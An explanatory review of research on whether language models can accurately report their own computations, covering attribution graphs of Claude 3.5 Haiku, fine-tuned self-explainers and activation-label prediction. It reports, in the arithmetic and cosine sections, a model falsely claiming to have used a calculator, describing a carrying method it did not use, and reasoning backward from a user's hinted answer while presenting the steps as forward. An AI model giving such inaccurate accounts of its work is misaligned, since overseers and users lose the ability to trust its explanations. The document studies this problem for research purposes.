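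When models were trained to write full explanations, their explanations helped weaker predictors with new claims but misled stronger ones with confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

### Accounting for the different results

The clearest evidence that the type of prediction matters comes from a single study by Blandfort and Pawar, who repeated the training on single answers with 30,000 examples for each of four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its predictions of its own rates hardly improved, with the average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved on single answers but gained little or nothing on rates.

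The researchers hypothesize that this is because a model can predict a single answer by answering silently, but a rate depends on what it would do in many situations, and it doesn't compute all of those while reading one question. The experiment doesn't show that models have privileged access to single answers, because no other model learned from the same examples.

Predicting the effect of an edit may be difficult for a similar reason. To predict it by answering silently, a model would have to work out long replies to a prompt it hasn't received and judge how often the behavior would appear in them. The models in Binder and colleagues' study also had trouble when their answers were long. In the explanation experiments, by contrast, the model only has to say what mattered, and the predictor uses that to predict the answer to the changed question.

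The outsider's evidence differed too. The model had a small lead when the outsider knew only the original question and the shared answer, and none when the outsider had learned from almost 24,000 claims about the model. The amount of evidence can't explain everything, because the tasks and models also changed, and Binder's team found clear leads over outsiders trained on even more examples.

Neither fine-tuning nor written reasoning accounts for why explanations showed an advantage and predicted rates did not. The models in both main comparisons had no special training in describing themselves. Written reasoning improved rate predictions for two of the three larger models, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general.

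The subject matter may be part of the reason. Most of the rates concern misconduct, which a model may have more incentive to misdescribe than how it judges heart disease. The explanation results give some support for this, since a model's own explanations had the smallest advantage (0.9 points) on the moral dilemmas. But that is only one dataset, and it differs from the others in more than its moral content.

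These studies support fairly narrow conclusions about self-knowledge. Without special training, the models' predictions of their own rates were hardly more specific to themselves than answers about AI agents in general. After training on about 24,000 examples, two models with 8 billion parameters had no detectable advantage in predicting the effects of edits. A model's explanations were slightly more informative about its later answers than an unrelated model's were, but that information could come from its beliefs about patients or employees. A stricter test would train a closely related model on the first model's past answers, have it explain new ones, and substitute its explanations for the first model's. If the first model's explanations still helped predictors more, shared beliefs or a poorly informed outsider would be much less likely to explain the difference.

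## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

Researchers can score a model's report about its habits or preferences against its behavior, but a report about how it computed something is harder to check because different methods can produce the same answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known check of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They compared this account with a map of the computation that had produced the answer.

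### Building an attribution graph

The map is an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced one another in producing an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a map of neurons is hard to read. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model using features, which are inactive most of the time and tend to respond to one recognizable kind of content. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. They then build a graph for one prompt at a time:

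1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one token to another, and hold them fixed.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activations, so that the imitation gives exactly the same output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
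5. Remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behavior explained.
6. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is how active feature s is and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up to its total input.

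The graph describes the imitation, which may not work the way the model does. The researchers test a graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose the groups and labels before measuring these effects.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5." If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. On this account, the model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the tens digit comes from the estimate of the whole sum. Ameisen and colleagues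 also distinguish a path of intermediate precision, so describing only two paths is a simplification.

The researchers labeled the features by giving the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charting where each feature responded. A feature for last digits responds in a regular grid, and one for the size of the total responds in a diagonal band. The chart completely describes a feature's behavior on sums in this range.

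The features for pairs of endings work like entries in a memorized addition table, and the network needs some intermediate step of this kind. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. If f(x, y) is that input for the sum x + y, it follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature that detects a sum of 5 in one step would need both terms on the left to be positive and both terms on the right to be zero or negative. That is impossible because the two sides are equal.

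When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they suppressed "ends in 9," it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. These answers don't show which method the model used, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1, so the school method would also have given a 9 in the tens place. The effects on other features are better evidence, because suppressing either last digit shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of the total mostly intact. In the school method, the tens column depends on the carry from the ones column, so disturbing the ones should have disturbed the tens.

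The feature for 6 and 9 also responds outside arithmetic problems. For instance, it is active when the model correctly predicts that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it less likely that the feature's role in 36 + 59 is a coincidence.

### What the wrong explanation shows

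Claude's account is partly right, since the model seems to have looked up the last digit of 6 + 9. But the graph shows no carrying and no separate step for adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions, and nothing in that process required its method to resemble the explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says only that this may be the reason. The idea is plausible, but it is inferred from how training works. The researchers traced how the model produced the answer 95, but not how it produced the words "carried the 1." A more direct test would compare attribution scores for the answer and the explanation to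 see whether they depend on the same parts of the model.

If the graph is right, the mismatch is strong evidence against the report, because an accurate description of the computation would not have mentioned carrying. A match would have been much weaker evidence for the report, because even if Claude had carried the 1, it could still have been repeating an explanation it had read in thousands of arithmetic lessons.

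Models differ in how they add. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) found that small networks trained only on addition settle on one highly accurate algorithm, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions in language models. If a model with such circuits said it had added the ones and then the tens, its report would be more accurate than Claude's, but the model might not know any more about itself.

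A model's correct description of a method that no textbook teaches would be better evidence. The random preference weights served the same purpose, because a model couldn't have worked them out from common sense. A correct description of Claude's two-path method would have been such evidence in 2024, but Anthropic published its account of the method in March 2025, so a model trained on later text might be repeating that account. Researchers also train some models to describe their internal processing, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

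A wrong or incomplete explanation doesn't show that the model had no access to the real cause. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations mentioned the expert. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model wrote the explanation without using its internal record of the expert's view, or used that record without naming it.

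### A justification instead of a report

"How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification. A teacher who asks a pupil this question wants to see steps that lead to 95, and Claude gave such steps. An adult who does the sum at a glance might well give the same reply. On this reading, Claude was justifying its answer, so its reply wasn't a wrong description of its computation.

The reply is worded as a past-tense account of what "I" did, which counts somewhat against reading it as a justification. But people also phrase justifications that way, and Lindsey and colleagues report only one version of the question. They could have asked the model to distinguish how it reached 95 from how someone could check it, and offered "I don't know" as an answer. If the model still said that it had carried the 1, the justification reading would be hard to defend. If the reply was only a justification,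 it wasn't a failed attempt at introspection, but it would still mislead a user who took it as a description of the computation.

The instruction to answer in one word also matters, because a model that writes out its working may really carry the 1 on the page. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied written addition in Olmo-3-7B after each of three stages of training. Dalton prevented the model from attending to one written step at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking steps that applied a carry changed the predictions more after the second and third stages than after the first. Working written by the final version also led to more correct answers than working written by the earlier versions, whichever version read it. A written carry can therefore be part of the computation in these models,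 but it doesn't always help. The second-stage model was also sensitive to carries but gained no comparable accuracy.

### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes before its final answer. In one problem, the model needs the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, which matches the steps it wrote.

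In another problem, Claude needs the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. Without a hint, it claims to have used a calculator. We can tell this is false without the graph, because Claude had no calculator. The graph shows no sign of any calculation, so Claude seems to be guessing, though this doesn't rule out a calculation that the method misses. For instance, Claude might favor certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is usually close to 1 or −1.

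In a third version, the user says they worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model has to multiply the cosine by 5 to reach its final answer, and it writes that the cosine is 0.8. (If the angle is in radians, the true value is about 0.76.) In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 lead to a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8. The model worked backward from the user's answer to a value that would produce it, but presented the steps as if they ran forward. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, as expected from the graph.

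The researchers then varied the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test shows whether the conclusion depends on the hint, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. The graph also shows that the hint affects the reasoning through the supposed value of the cosine.

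The match between the model's written reasoning and its computation in the square-root problem is easier to explain than a correct report after the fact would be. The model can read an intermediate result it has written and use it in the next step, so writing the step down is partly how the model carries it out. Taking the square root of 64 is also the textbook method. The match shows that the written reasoning was accurate in this instance, but not that the model was monitoring its computation.

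### What the graphs leave out

These comparisons are only as reliable as the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Researchers from several organizations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts attribution graphs.

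One gap is whatever the features fail to reproduce, which appears in the graph as error terms that nobody can interpret or trace further back. A carry could in principle be hidden there. Dalton found that simple classifiers could read carries from Olmo-3-7B's activations, but it is unclear whether the model uses them. Dalton replaced activations with those from a matching problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer. In 64 attempts, this never produced the predicted answer. A more flexible method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. A carry depends only on the digits being added, so the classifiers may have detected information that the model uses for other purposes.

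The graphs also take attention patterns as given. They show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B for the year World War II ended, the graph led back to the option's letter but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. In the cosine problem, the graph can't show why the model relied on the user's answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since extended the graphs to partly explain attention patterns.

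The imitation can also respond differently from the model it imitates. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

Finally, researchers have to interpret the features, which can take hours for a single short prompt. Addition is unusually easy because they can test a feature on every possible sum. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled the same features from examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5. In most other subjects, researchers can't test every case to correct such mistakes.

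Automated labeling has the same difficulty. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), GPT-5 mini described features of the small model Gemma-2-2B from text examples and sorted them into named groups. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 prompts. But on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most groups were named after symbols in the problem, such as a digit or the plus sign.

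Part of the reason may be that Gemma-2-2B adds differently from Claude. In both addition graphs Patel and colleagues show, the model also produced only the first digit of the answer, so an exact last digit was of little use. But they blame the labels for being too coarse. The groups still scored well on a standard test of interpretability. Given a group's name, another model picked out the feature that belonged to it 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The test measures whether the features in a group belong together, and they can belong together without showing how the model adds.

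Other tools use more than text examples. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by what influences them and what they influence. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had AI agents propose an explanation for each component and test it by intervening, including on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. They found the agents promising but concluded that reliable validation is still the main obstacle. Vague labels are a serious problem for checking self-reports because they fit too many accounts. A researcher whose graph of 36 + 59 had only the labels "digit" and "plus sign" would have had no grounds for rejecting Claude's explanation that it carried the 1.

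## Training models to explain their own internal computation

Claude seems to have learned its account of addition from people's explanations. Researchers can instead use interpretability tools to find out what a model computes, then train the model on correct descriptions of that computation. Belinda Li and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025, revised February 2026).

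Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model, the explainer, to answer questions about another, the target, which stayed fixed. An explainer that starts as a copy of the target is describing itself, or nearly so. They also trained explainers from other models on the same examples, to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computation does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Li co-wrote, lists this among the core hypotheses of research on how models work internally.

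### Features, patches and hints

In feature questions, the model describes the kind of text that activates a feature. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, represented by a vector v. Its activity at a word is the dot product of v with the activations there. If a feature is most active on "Tokyo," "NYC" and "Paris," a good description is "city names." Li and colleagues used a published collection of features for Llama-3.1-8B. They used labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. A language model had written each label after reading text that activates the feature.

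Patching questions are about how activation patching would affect the target's output. For example, the target is given the prompt "Paris is the capital of" followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers replace its activations at one word, across a block of eight layers, with activations from the same prompt about Rome. They record whether the most likely answer changes, perhaps from France to Italy. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it will be.

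For hint questions, the explainer predicts whether removing a hint from the input would change the target's answer. The researchers run the target on multiple-choice questions from MMLU with and without the hint to see whether its answer changes. For Llama, the hint gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question," a wording that changed Llama's answer about half the time.

Only the hint questions avoid intervening on activations altogether.

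| Question | Source of the correct answer | Intervention on activations |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | Automatically written labels | None in the target, but the explainer receives the feature's vector as if it were a word |
| What would this patch change? | Performing the patch | Yes, in the target |
| Would removing the hint change the answer? | Running the target with and without the hint | None |

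In a feature question, the vector replaces a word in the prompt, as in "What does [v] mean at layer 12?" This resembles concept injection, except that the prompt shows where the vector is, so the explainer only has to say what the vector means, not detect it. Patching questions include a vector in the same way.

Training raises the probability that the explainer assigns to the correct explanation, as it does with introspection adapters. The researchers also trained a projection for two of the outside explainers, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. A projection is a grid of weights that, here, converts the target's vectors into a form the explainer can use.

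### Describing features

The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each description with the Neuronpedia label and scored it from 0 to 100. For a second measure, which doesn't need a label, another model (the simulator) uses the description to predict how active the vector will be at each word of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. With this measure, the researchers could also test vectors unlike those in training. Some were the target's whole activations at a word, and others were the difference between its activations on two sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

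| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Features (judge) | Features (simulator) | Whole activations (simulator) | Differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
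| Nearest neighbor | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbor method finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its label. Llama outscores this method, so the explainer did more than memorize examples. The untrained model's scores are high estimates because they come from the best of five attempts with the vector at different strengths.

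The model also needed little training data to describe its own features. Trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of those available), it reached 71% of its final score from the judge. That was about 54 points, close to what the nearest-neighbor method scored with the full set. Qwen reached only 35% of its final score, or about 25 points. Labeling features is expensive, so needing fewer labels could be useful whatever the reason for it.

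### A close relative does just as well

Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, is a different model with the same architecture and very similar training. It described the target's features as well as the target did, since the 0.8-point difference is within the range of chance. The target's chat-trained version did equally well on the judge's score. Taken literally, the privileged access hypothesis predicts that the target would beat both. Li and colleagues state the result more carefully in one place, saying that a model's features are best explained by "itself and its variants."

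Their replication with Google's Gemma-2-9B is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a model has a special advantage in explaining its own features. Gemma scored 43.5 on its own features, while its chat-trained version scored 57.1 on them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely more than the nearest-neighbor method. Li and colleagues suggest that the skills Gemma gained from chat training mattered more than the small mismatch the training introduced between the two versions.

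The successful explainers encode information in much the same way as the target model. When the researchers compared activations on the same text, Llama-3-8B's were about 97% similar to the target's, the chat version's 85%, the aligned 70B model's 21% and Qwen's 0.1%. Scores on whole activations follow the same order. This matches what Song, Mahowald and Hu found for models' statements about their own probabilities.

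The 70B model provides a more direct test, because the researchers changed the alignment and kept the model the same. In one version, the projection started with random weights. In the other, they first trained the projection Π on ordinary text to minimize

‖h_explainer − Π h_target‖,

the distance between the explainer's own activations and the converted activations of the target. This raised the judge's score from 63.9 to 74.1, only about 2 points below the target's score for itself. On the simulator's measure for features, the two were level.

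The aligned model still scored lower than the target on whole activations, at 33.8 compared with 49.7. The target may have a real advantage, or a linear projection may be too simple to convert one model's activations into another's. Li and colleagues report no aligned version of Qwen. Qwen had to learn the conversion along with the task, which meant fitting almost 17 million weights for each layer. That alone could explain why it needed so many more examples.

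Singh and colleagues think architecture explains the advantage without a separate process of introspection. A model already works in its own representational space, while any other model must first learn a translation. Similarly, people can usually read their own handwriting more easily than a stranger can, without examining their own minds.

Li (2026) had already accepted much of this account of the mechanism in her blog post *Introspective Interpretability*. She argues that a model can explain itself in the representational format it already uses, while an outside explainer has to learn an extra alignment. She counts this as one of the reasons for privileged access, which she values partly because obtaining explanations then takes fewer resources. She and Singh's group therefore largely agree about why the model has an advantage, but they disagree about whether such an advantage should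 be called introspection.

Li leaves open whether the model builds a representation of itself and consults it, or applies a general procedure for translating activations into words. One of her team's checks favors translation. When they left the layer number out of the question, 77% of the words and word fragments in the model's descriptions stayed the same, and when they gave a wrong layer number, 75% did. The model seems to interpret the vector without using information about where in the network it came from. Adapters trained on planted behaviors raised the same doubt about whether a model was reporting self-knowledge or decoding.

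### Predicting the effects of patches and hints

The next table gives the results for patching and hint questions, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right. The F1 score measures only how well the model predicts whether the answer changes.

| Explainer | Patching: exact match | Patching: F1 | Hints: exact match | Hints: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
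| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 48.6% | 77.5 | 63.8% | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 75.1 | 56.7% | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 31.4 | 8.1% | 33.4 |

Llama led by about 7 points in exact matches on both tasks, too large a gap to be chance. With Qwen as the target, Qwen led by about 10 points on patching and 25 on hints. Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half.

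By F1 score, Qwen was nearly as good as Llama at predicting whether Llama's answer would change. Llama's lead came mostly from knowing what the answer would be. The prompt includes the multiple-choice question, so Llama can work out what it would answer without the hint by answering silently, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments. This doesn't require any knowledge of how the hint affected the computation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the hint task resembles the earlier work in this respect.

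An explainer can do well on patching questions without examining the patched activation, so these questions are a weaker test of knowledge about internal mechanisms than they seem. When the researchers trained a version of Llama that never received the vector, its exact-match score fell only from 48.6% to 45.2%, still higher than Qwen's score with the vector. The prompt lists the possible answers, and the location of the patch is often enough to predict its effect, which an outside model can also learn to do. In the training data, patching the original answer's place in the list changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases when the patch was in the second of the four blocks of layers. Patching the place of an answer that belonged to neither prompt changed the output in only 63 of 604 cases when the patch was in the last block.

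Li and colleagues compared only Llama and Qwen on these tasks. They did not include a closely related model such as Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear whether any advantage is specific to the model itself or shared by similar models.

The outsider, Qwen, was also weaker than the one in Li's later definition of privileged access. Li's outsider has equal resources and access to the model's inputs and outputs, while Qwen had only the training examples. As with Binder and colleagues' predictions, an outsider able to run the model could ask it the question with and without the hint.

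The advantage may also depend on the task being narrow, since *Would this change your answer?* found no advantage when it tested the same two models on more varied edits.

### Mistakes in the labels

Running the target model gives a definite answer to a patching or hint question. Feature labels are less certain because another model generates them, and they may be wrong. Attribution graphs also depend on such labels.

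Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed only about 27 of these scores to errors by the explainer. In about 44 cases the label was vague or wrong, and in 11 the judge had made a mistake. The remaining features were active so rarely that they would be hard for anyone to describe. In one case of a bad label, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not." The explainer correctly described these as phrases that express contrast, but the label mentioned technical terms about computation.

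The explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher on the simulator's measure than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3), which suggests that it averaged out some of the labels' errors. However, the researchers had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it isn't an independent check. They also examined only failures, which could miss cases where the explainer had learned the labeling model's recurring errors and scored well on a feature that both had described wrongly.

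These errors probably don't account for the differences between explainers, because all of them learned from the same labels. But they make it hard to say how accurate any explainer is. A judge's score of 76.2 measures agreement with the labels, so even a perfect description of every feature would score less than 100.

### Explaining the original model or the tuned copy

Even when the explainer starts as a copy of the target model, training changes it slightly, so it ends up describing the model it was before training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but argue that explaining the original model is more useful because that is the one people want to understand.

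One way to reduce the problem is to keep the model's weights fixed. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, instead training a tiny adapter on vectors and their labels. The adapter adjusts a vector before the model processes it. In one version it only added a single vector, yet the resulting descriptions were better than the labels used in training. As with the single vector that helped models disclose planted behaviors, the small size of the addition suggests that most of the ability was already in the model. The result also fits the shared-format explanation, because the vectors are in the model's own format.

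A second approach is to check which model the explanations fit. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained Qwen3-8B on hint questions using the original model's behavior as the correct answers. They added a term to keep its ordinary answers stable:

L = −E[log p(e | q)] + λ × KL(original ‖ tuned).

The first term is the usual training loss, where q is a question, e is the correct explanation and p is the probability the model gives to it. KL measures how far the tuned model's answer probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The tuned model's behavior still changed somewhat. Its explanations were right about its own current behavior 88% of the time and about the original's 78.5% of the time. If it had only memorized the training explanations, its explanations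 should have fit the original model better. When the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the tuned model's current behavior in 79% of cases, including 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests.

Without the added term, the model's behavior drifted further and the result reversed, and its explanations fit the original model better than the trained one. Li and colleagues trained their explainers without such a term, so the explainers' answers to hint questions may have described the original target more accurately than they described the finished explainer.

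Guo and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the tuned one. Binder and colleagues' study had no comparison between models this similar. The copy scored 78.5%, almost 10 points below the tuned model's score for itself, so being the same model mattered here, unlike with feature descriptions. The likely reason is that the copy's behavior also drifted during training, and its explanations followed its own new behavior more closely than its target's. If each model answers silently and reports the result, it will be most accurate about itself, even when a nearly identical model has learned from the same facts.

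These results are evidence against the idea that the model relies on a stored description of itself. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. It received no explanations for the nonsense questions, but it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from them 90.5% of the time. A model that had never seen those questions predicted the trained model's answers only at chance.

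Guo and colleagues say they are not claiming that the models have metacognitive awareness or full access to their own computation. They trained and tested each model on a single kind of task, and their account of when explanations follow a model's current behavior is incomplete. They hypothesized that explanations do so when the training explanations mostly agree with that behavior. When they deliberately corrupted some of the training explanations, the model's explanations followed its current behavior if at least about 70% of the training explanations were correct, but not at 60%. However, some results contradicted the hypothesis when they varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

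## Predicting labels computed from a model's hidden states

Training a model to explain its own computation also changes the model. A method borrowed from neuroscience requires no training. Researchers record a model's hidden states (another name for its activations) as it processes some text, and convert the recording into a label such as 0 or 1. They then put many labeled examples in a prompt and ask the model to label a new example. Researchers only read the activations, so they check the model's answer against a state that arose naturally.

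Neuroscientists use a related method called neurofeedback. For instance, a person looks at pictures of spiders while a screen shows a score for their brain's fear response, and they learn to lower the score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models to separate a computation from the ability to monitor it. In one of the paper's examples, Claude estimated the total while doing addition but left the estimate out of its explanation.

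### From activations to labels

Ji-An and colleagues used first-person sentences about right and wrong actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and average its activations at one layer over all the words, which gives a vector h.
2. Calculate a = w · h, where w is a chosen direction in the model's activations.
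3. Label the sentence 1 if a is above the median for that direction, and 0 otherwise.
4. Show the model many labeled sentences, and tell it that each label is a score for the activation of its brain.
5. Ask for the label of a new sentence.

They chose the direction w in two ways. In one version, they trained a classifier to tell moral from immoral sentences using the model's activations, and used the direction it learned. In the other, they used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. The first component captures the most variation and the 512th very little, and a component may have no obvious meaning.

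Llama-3.1-8B labeled new sentences more accurately as the number of examples grew. It did best with the moral direction, and better with early principal components than with late ones. A classifier with access to the activations did much better than the model. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them. They say they don't claim to have found any ability beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

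### Paris or New York

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used labels for a more complicated state, in which two answers compete while the model reasons. For example, a prompt might say that according to Encyclopedia Britannica the capital of France is New York, then ask for the capital of France, which the model has learned is Paris.

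To measure how strongly each answer is present, the researchers copy a vector from the model's activations into a second run of the model, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x." If the model goes on to mention Paris, they count the vector as containing Paris. The first run is unaffected. The belief dominance of an answer b during a piece of reasoning g is

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) × Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b),

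where hᵢₗ is the vector at position i and layer l, ψ is 1 if the vector contains b and 0 if it doesn't, |g| is the number of positions, and L is the number of layers. A score of 0.4 for Paris means that 40% of the vectors contain it. A "belief" in this sense is a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true.

The researchers calculated one score for the stored answer and another for the prompt's answer, and sorted each score into low, middle or high. They used 300 questions, each with a false claim stated plainly, attributed to Britannica, or attributed to an anonymous Reddit post. The model saw 30 labeled questions, ten for each label, and then labeled new ones. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the stored answer and 54% for the prompt's answer, while Gemma 3 27B was right 48% and 42% of the time.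 On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Llama was barely above chance.

These labels describe activations from an earlier run, in which the model reasoned its way to an answer. The model doesn't repeat that reasoning when it labels a question, so it has to predict what its activations would be. This is similar to predicting its own answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that the difference between the two scores predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases, so a model could label questions fairly well by silently working out which answer it would give.

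### The same labels from the input alone

Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels could be predicted without access to the model's processing. With the moral direction, a model may predict the labels from the sentences' content alone, because sentences about kind acts get one label and sentences about cruel acts get the other. The researchers removed this clue by randomly shuffling the moral labels before they trained the classifier. The classifier then learned an arbitrary direction, but the new labels still came from the model's activations in the same way. Accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

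This test may be too hard. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a few hundred examples can't single out an arbitrary direction among them, so even a predictor that could read the activations might fail. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with enough examples, using a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, and its accuracy was still low. A model might have access to its activations and still be unable to learn such a rule from examples in a prompt, but the result removes the main evidence that it was using that access.

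For the principal components, the researchers trained simple classifiers on input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word or word fragment before its first layer. A word has the same embedding in every sentence, so the average embedding of a sentence reflects which words it contains but not their order or how the model interprets them. When trained on as many examples as the models saw, these classifiers predicted the labels about as well as the models did, and often better.

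For belief dominance, the classifiers received even less information. One received only the embeddings of the question's subject and the prompt's answer, such as "France" and "New York." The other received only those of the stored answer and the prompt's answer, such as "Paris" and "New York." Neither input indicated whether the claim came from Britannica or Reddit, or even that there was a conflict.

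| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, stored answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| The model | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and the prompt's answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given both answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Both classifiers beat the model in every column, though by only 1 to 3 points for Llama and the prompt's answer. The first row makes the models look worse than they were, because they had been shown equal numbers of each label and so had no information about which was most common in the test. When Singh and colleagues also balanced the test questions, the models scored between 39% and 47% and the classifiers between 48% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing.

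The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the comparison doesn't show which learns better, but it does show that a classifier can reach the models' accuracy from the names alone. Singh and colleagues suspect the reason is how common the names are. Models have learned more about things that appear often in their training data, and how well a model has learned a fact affects whether it accepts a claim that contradicts it.

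### Why a correct label need not come from the state

The problem arises in the following way:

1. The model's weights are fixed, so the input determines its activations.
2. The researchers calculate the label from the activations, so the input also determines the label.
3. In some cases a simple rule links the two, such as "kind acts get a 1."
4. The model can learn this rule from the examples and apply it to a new sentence.
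5. Its answer is then correct, but it didn't need the activation that the researchers measured.

Suppose a researcher measures people's pulses while they read stories and marks each story "fast" or "slow." A reader who notices that ghost stories are marked "fast" can predict the next story's label without feeling their own pulse, and so can a friend who has seen the same labeled stories.

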